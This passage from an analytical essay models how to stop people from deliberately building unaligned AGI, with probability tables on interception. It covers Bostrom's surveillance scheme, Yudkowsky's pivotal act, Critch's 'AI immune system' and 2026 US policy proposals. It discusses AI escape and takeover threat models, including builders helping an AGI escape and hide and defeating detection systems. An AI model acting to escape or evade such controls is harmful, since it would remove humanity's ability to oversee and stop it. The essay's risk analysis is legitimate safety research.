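| Limit access to hardware, models and methods | Number of capable actors | Falling costs undo it, and nobody can recall a published model |
| Make successionism less appealing | Motivated fraction | A few committed people may be enough |
| Detect and stop attempts | Success probability | It must stop nearly all of them if there are many |
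| Strengthen defences | Chance of defeating defences (q) | Nobody can test them fully in advance |

### Limiting who can build

Bostrom considers four routes by which a vulnerable world could become stable: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing that stops crimes before they happen, and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. Halting technological development would mean ending invention almost everywhere, which he would consider a catastrophe in itself. He sees more sense in giving up particular lines of research, such as laser enrichment of uranium, which would make bombs easier to produce but electricity only slightly cheaper. The closest equivalent in AI might be research that makes it possible to train powerful systems on a small budget.

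Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everyone owns a synthesis machine. An AI company that runs an AGI on its own computers and watches for misuse follows the same plan. Releasing the AGI's parameters is more like selling everyone a synthesis machine.

Limits on access mostly delay the risk. If the number of capable actors doubles every year, a measure that keeps out nine in ten of them delays any given level of risk by 3.3 years. One way to use that delay is to follow Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that protection arrives first. The delay helps much less if defences are not improving.

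The limits may also mostly exclude people who don't want to build unaligned AGI. Suppose 10,000 actors are capable of building AGI, and ten of them want to build an unaligned one. A new rule cuts the 10,000 to 1,000, but the ten try harder than the others to get around it, and five succeed. The number of capable actors has fallen by 90 per cent, but the risk has fallen by only about half.

### When persuasion stops helping

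If 100 people are motivated and able to try building unaligned AGI, and each has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, at least one is almost certain to succeed. Persuading 90 of them to give up only lowers the chance to 99.9 per cent, and persuading 95 lowers it to 97 per cent. The chance is still 75 per cent when two remain and 50 per cent when one does. Almost all of the benefit comes from persuading the last few people, who are likely to be the hardest to persuade.

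Persuasion is much more effective when few people can build AGI. Bostrom considers persuasion more promising in the first years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use the technology and closer screening of applicants could noticeably reduce the risk. For AGI, those would be the years when only a few companies could build it. An AI company that asked its senior staff what they thought of human extinction might then do more good than a campaign aimed at the general public, though a determined successionist could lie about their views.

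### How good interception has to be

Suppose 100 groups deliberately try to build unaligned AGI, and each would have a 50 per cent chance of success if nobody interfered. To hold the chance of even one success to 5 per cent, the authorities must reduce each group's chance to about 0.05 per cent, since 1 − 0.9995^100 is about 0.05. They would have to stop about 99.9 per cent of attempts, because half of those they miss will succeed.

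| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of at least one build from 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | practically 100% |
| 90% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 5% |

Keeping the chance that any attempt succeeds to about 10 per cent would require a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt if there were ten, or a 90 per cent chance if there were only one. Good defences would lower that requirement. If only one completed AGI in ten could cause a catastrophe, a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 100 attempts would keep the chance of catastrophe to about 10 per cent.

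A 99.9 per cent rate also depends on the system having no weakness that every builder could use. A 5 per cent chance of such a weakness would alone account for almost all of the permitted risk.

How easily an attempt to build unaligned AGI can be intercepted depends on how long it takes, how visible it is, and whether it looks different from permitted activity, as Bostrom says of dangerous technologies in general. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are optimistic about verifying an international agreement not to build superintelligence, because they think such a project would look very different from civilian AI. But they assume that only well-resourced states could afford one. If AGI became cheap to build, inspectors would have to tell a successionist's training run apart from thousands of ordinary ones on the same rented computers.

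### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficient policing might require. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. The cameras can see what people type, so there is no need to break encrypted messages. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global economic output if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year.

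A system for catching people who try to build unaligned AGI would also accuse innocent people. Suppose 100 of the world's eight billion people are preparing to build it, and the system wrongly accuses one innocent person in a million. It would accuse 8,000 innocent people, or 80 for every builder. If it wrongly accused one in 1,000, it would accuse eight million. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up 100 innocent people for each real plotter. A secret AGI project might give no such warning before it was too late, so that support might never form.

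Policing within countries would also require global governance, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens could shelter the builders. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its opinions on everyone. He also acknowledges that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way. He does not say whether the protection would be worth these risks.

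One danger of a captured government is that its leaders could be successionists, who favour replacing humanity. If one authority controlled all AGI, there would be only one capable actor and the unilateralist's curse would disappear. But a 1 per cent chance that its leaders came to favour replacing humanity would be a 1 per cent chance that they deliberately built unaligned AGI, with nobody left to prevent it. That may be far better than a near-certainty that one of many builders would do so, but it is worse if the risk from many builders was already below 1 per cent.

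Governments can't safely wait until the danger is obvious. Bostrom points out that the superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades without removing it, even though everyone accepted it was real. He suggests building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. But he also quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too useful to anyone who later wanted to abuse it.

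### Whether the successionists make a difference

Successionists would not be the only people building unaligned AGIs. Suppose λ, the expected number of unaligned builds, is 5 from careless and profit-seeking builders and 1 from successionists. The chance of at least one unaligned build is then 1 − e^(−6), or 99.8 per cent. Persuading every successionist to give up, or arresting them all, would lower it to 1 − e^(−5), or 99.3 per cent, a drop of about half a percentage point.

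Successionists matter much more if something can change the other builders' behaviour. A company that might build an unaligned AGI by mistake doesn't want one, so it may respond to a warning, a fine, or the offer of better alignment techniques. Suppose such measures reduce the careless builders' λ from 5 to 0.5. The chance that someone builds an unaligned AGI is then 78 per cent with the successionists still active and 39 per cent without them, so stopping them would halve the remaining risk. If the careless builders disappeared, the chance would still be 63 per cent because of the successionists.

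Evidence of danger can make a racing government more cautious, but it might encourage a successionist. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states see the harm from losing control as small compared with the prize, both race. As the harm they expect rises, a mutual pause becomes stable if they trust each other, and when it is high enough, each does best to pause whatever the other does. A successionist has no such threshold, because they regard the loss of human control as a benefit.

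Deliberate builds could also be more dangerous than accidental ones, because the builder may help the AGI escape and hide. Suppose each of the five expected accidental builds has a 1 per cent chance of defeating the defences, and the one expected deliberate build has a 10 per cent chance. The chance of catastrophe is then about 14 per cent. Removing the successionists cuts it to about 5 per cent, while removing all the careless builders cuts it only to 10 per cent. In this example, about two-thirds of the risk comes from the successionists, although they are responsible for only one of the six expected builds.

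### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

If AGI will spread and neither persuasion nor policing can stop every dangerous builder, the first people with an aligned AGI might use it to prevent anyone else from building AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal act", and his *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues for one because the technology will spread. Yudkowsky reasons that suitable chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving, so about two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker groups. If every powerful developer held back, that would only postpone the problem unless hardware and software both stopped improving worldwide.

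Building a safe but weak AI doesn't help, because it doesn't stop the next developer. The owner needs an AI that can do something very large. Yudkowsky's example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to indicate roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. He says that every pivotal act he knows of is outside the range of what people consider acceptable.

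He also denies that a weak pivotal act exists. If an AI too weak to be dangerous could stop everyone else from building AGI, people could probably do it now without the AI. An AI strong enough to succeed is strong enough to kill everyone if its owner has aligned it badly. In terms of the four factors, a successful act would reduce the number of capable actors almost to zero, but attempting it means trusting an AGI with enough power to be dangerous if it is unaligned.

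A government that planned such an act might also provoke a war. Katzke and Futerman argue that if a superintelligence could defeat any rival's military, including its nuclear deterrent, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the project succeeded, they expect that whoever controlled the system would have too much power at home for a democracy's checks and balances to restrain.

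### Critch's collective process

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first developer should therefore shut the others down by force. He thinks a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help to regulate the technology.

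Critch thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company planning one has to hire people who are willing to attack other companies' property, and such people may also come to distrust one another. Rivals who hear of the plan will fear for their safety and race harder. If the company obtains a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anybody can stop them. Critch wants humanity to have ways of destroying the hardware that runs an out-of-control AI, but doesn't want to leave the planning to AGI developers.

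*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), a sequel, describes an "AI immune system" that the alternative might produce. The whole internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices could disable computers that appear to be running rogue AI. Many states and companies would each build a part of the system. Critch doesn't predict that they would succeed, but argues that this approach would be safer and would frighten people less than one laboratory planning to change the whole world by itself.

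Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded milder only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what they would do to countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure that the people in charge would remain friendly. Another commenter doubted that anyone could build an unhackable system for detecting rogue AIs, since it would have to be complicated and frequently updated. A third asked what would happen if the system wrongly identified a rogue AI in China or Russia and fired on it.

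The disagreement is mainly about whether institutions will act. A commenter on the first post observed that people who favour pivotal acts usually do so because they don't expect to convince bodies like the United Nations, and added that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. A collective process also risks the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If ten states must all take part, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is only 35 per cent. Yet the regulation that Critch describes could do some good without everyone's participation. Nine states that restrict access to AGI would still reduce the number of capable actors, whereas a partly completed pivotal act might only cause a war.

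### The curse on the rescuer

Someone who carries out a pivotal act acts alone on behalf of everybody, so the unilateralist's curse applies to them as well as to someone who deliberately builds unaligned AGI. It may even fit them better, because the model assumes that agents share a goal. The owners of the first aligned AGIs would presumably all want humanity to survive but disagree about whether intervening would help, and the most confident owner would be the one to intervene. If five owners made errors as large as those in the model's main example, at least one would go ahead with a harmful intervention 58 per cent of the time.

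The owner also has to judge whether its own AGI is aligned. The most confident owner may have done the best work, or may have missed a fault that other owners would have noticed. If it has missed a fault, ordering a pivotal act gives an unaligned AGI the means and permission to act on a vast scale.

Believing the argument about cheap AGI makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because almost any gamble can look reasonable to an owner who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, even if that belief is mistaken. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and a 60 per cent chance that intervening would cause one. Intervening looks safer, but if the true chance without intervention is 30 per cent, it doubles the danger.

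People who are only trying to build AGI first may fall into the same trap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, analyses a race between two developers in which second place is worth nothing. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of building, D the loss from a disaster and π the chance that the winner's AGI is aligned. The developer that builds first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. The one that waits expects −(1 − π)D, because a disaster would harm both developers. The term −(1 − π)D is in both expressions, so it cancels out, and building first beats waiting whenever πV > I.

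Suppose π is 0.8, I is 1 and D is 100. Each developer would rather build than wait if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but the winner expects a net benefit, after allowing for disaster, only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. The "suicide region" lies between those values, where both developers race even though the winner also expects to lose. A worse disaster enlarges this region without making either developer more cautious.

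Now suppose each developer thinks that its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 per cent. At most one of them can be right that its own is safer, but to each, waiting seems to add ten percentage points to the risk of disaster, so building first is worth an extra 10. The paper calls this a "saviour premium". Each developer would now build first even if the prize were worth nothing, and the premium would double if disaster were twice as bad.

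The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will definitely build if you wait. If there were an even chance that it would never build, the prize in the first example would have to exceed 13.75 before racing looked better than waiting, and a worse disaster would raise that figure. Roussel and colleagues assume that a rival may hold back, which is why they find that fear favours a pause, while in the suicide-region model it doesn't. An agreement that makes restraint believable could make their assumption the more realistic one.

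The paper proposes making developers liable for harm and sharing the prize. In its first example, second place would have to receive about 49 per cent of the prize to remove the suicide region. Either remedy could restrain a company that wanted profit, but neither would appeal to a successionist, who wants AI to replace humanity and expects no court to survive that. Someone who races only to keep AGI out of worse hands is easier to persuade, because they have reason to accept the principle of conformity and to stop if others credibly agree to stop too.

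### What the policies of 2026 would reach

Most American measures under discussion in 2026 focus on the leading companies. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. This access could reveal that a model is dangerous before customers get it or the company publishes its parameters, but it would not help against someone who trained a model in secret and did not intend to show it to the government.

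Export controls make it harder for builders in some countries to obtain advanced chips, which reduces the number of actors there who could build AGI. They do little to stop a builder in the exporting country, or one who can rent computers elsewhere.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a pause but wants legislation for frontier AI based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. The first three principles would mainly reduce accidents. The speed limit might also delay when AGI becomes cheap, giving defenders more time. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools for defending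 against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, so the essay also relies on lowering q.

Embedded evaluators could stop even a successionist who worked at a leading company. An executive who ordered staff to leave out the alignment work would have to hide the order from outsiders who had the same access as employees. But no evaluators would be present if five people modified an open-weight model in a rented office.

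An earlier draft bill from Anthropic shows how hard it is to decide whom such rules should cover. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier system, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that this would eventually include much smaller startups. But the threshold would miss the builder who trains an AGI for $130,000, who at the prices estimated earlier would use about 5 to 7 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/140 of the threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today will fall below the threshold in about 15 months. Sacks could be right that the rule would reach startups, since their ordinary training runs will grow, but it could still miss a small AGI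 project.

The draft would also have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). An unaligned AGI would easily meet that standard, but officials would have to know about it first. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Amodei's November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

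*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would explicitly cover small builders by barring any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence broadly enough to include AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any such system. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the agency had set its rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

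The bill would apply to everyone, but against small builders it would be only as effective as the effort to find and stop them. The threat of prison might not deter a builder, but it could frighten a landlord, a computer supplier or a wavering team member into informing. The bill's broad definition could make detection harder. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, inspectors would have to pick out a few successionist projects among many other violations.

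Sanders had already proposed a cruder limit on hardware in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. A shortage of computing power would raise costs for small builders, but they could still rent existing hardware, and better algorithms would keep reducing how much they needed.

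| Policy | Factor it mainly acts on | Would it bind a small builder? |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Number of capable actors, if it delays dangerous releases | No |
| Export controls on chips | Number of capable actors abroad | Only in the restricted countries, and less if they can rent |
| Amodei's five principles | Accidents at leading companies, and the time left to prepare defences | Not directly |
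| Sanders and Casar's ban | Number of capable actors and success probability | Yes in law, but only if officials find the project |
| Data centre moratorium | Number of capable actors | Indirectly, through the price of computing |

None of these policies directly reduces the appeal of successionism. The share of capable actors they cover also depends on when AGI arrives and how fast it becomes cheap. As long as only a dozen organisations can build AGI, rules for frontier companies cover most of the capable actors in the countries that adopt them, including any successionist executives. Once a developer publishes an AGI's parameters, the same rules could cover almost none of the people able to misuse it. The decision to publish or withhold the parameters may therefore matter more than any later attempt to police the people who download the model.
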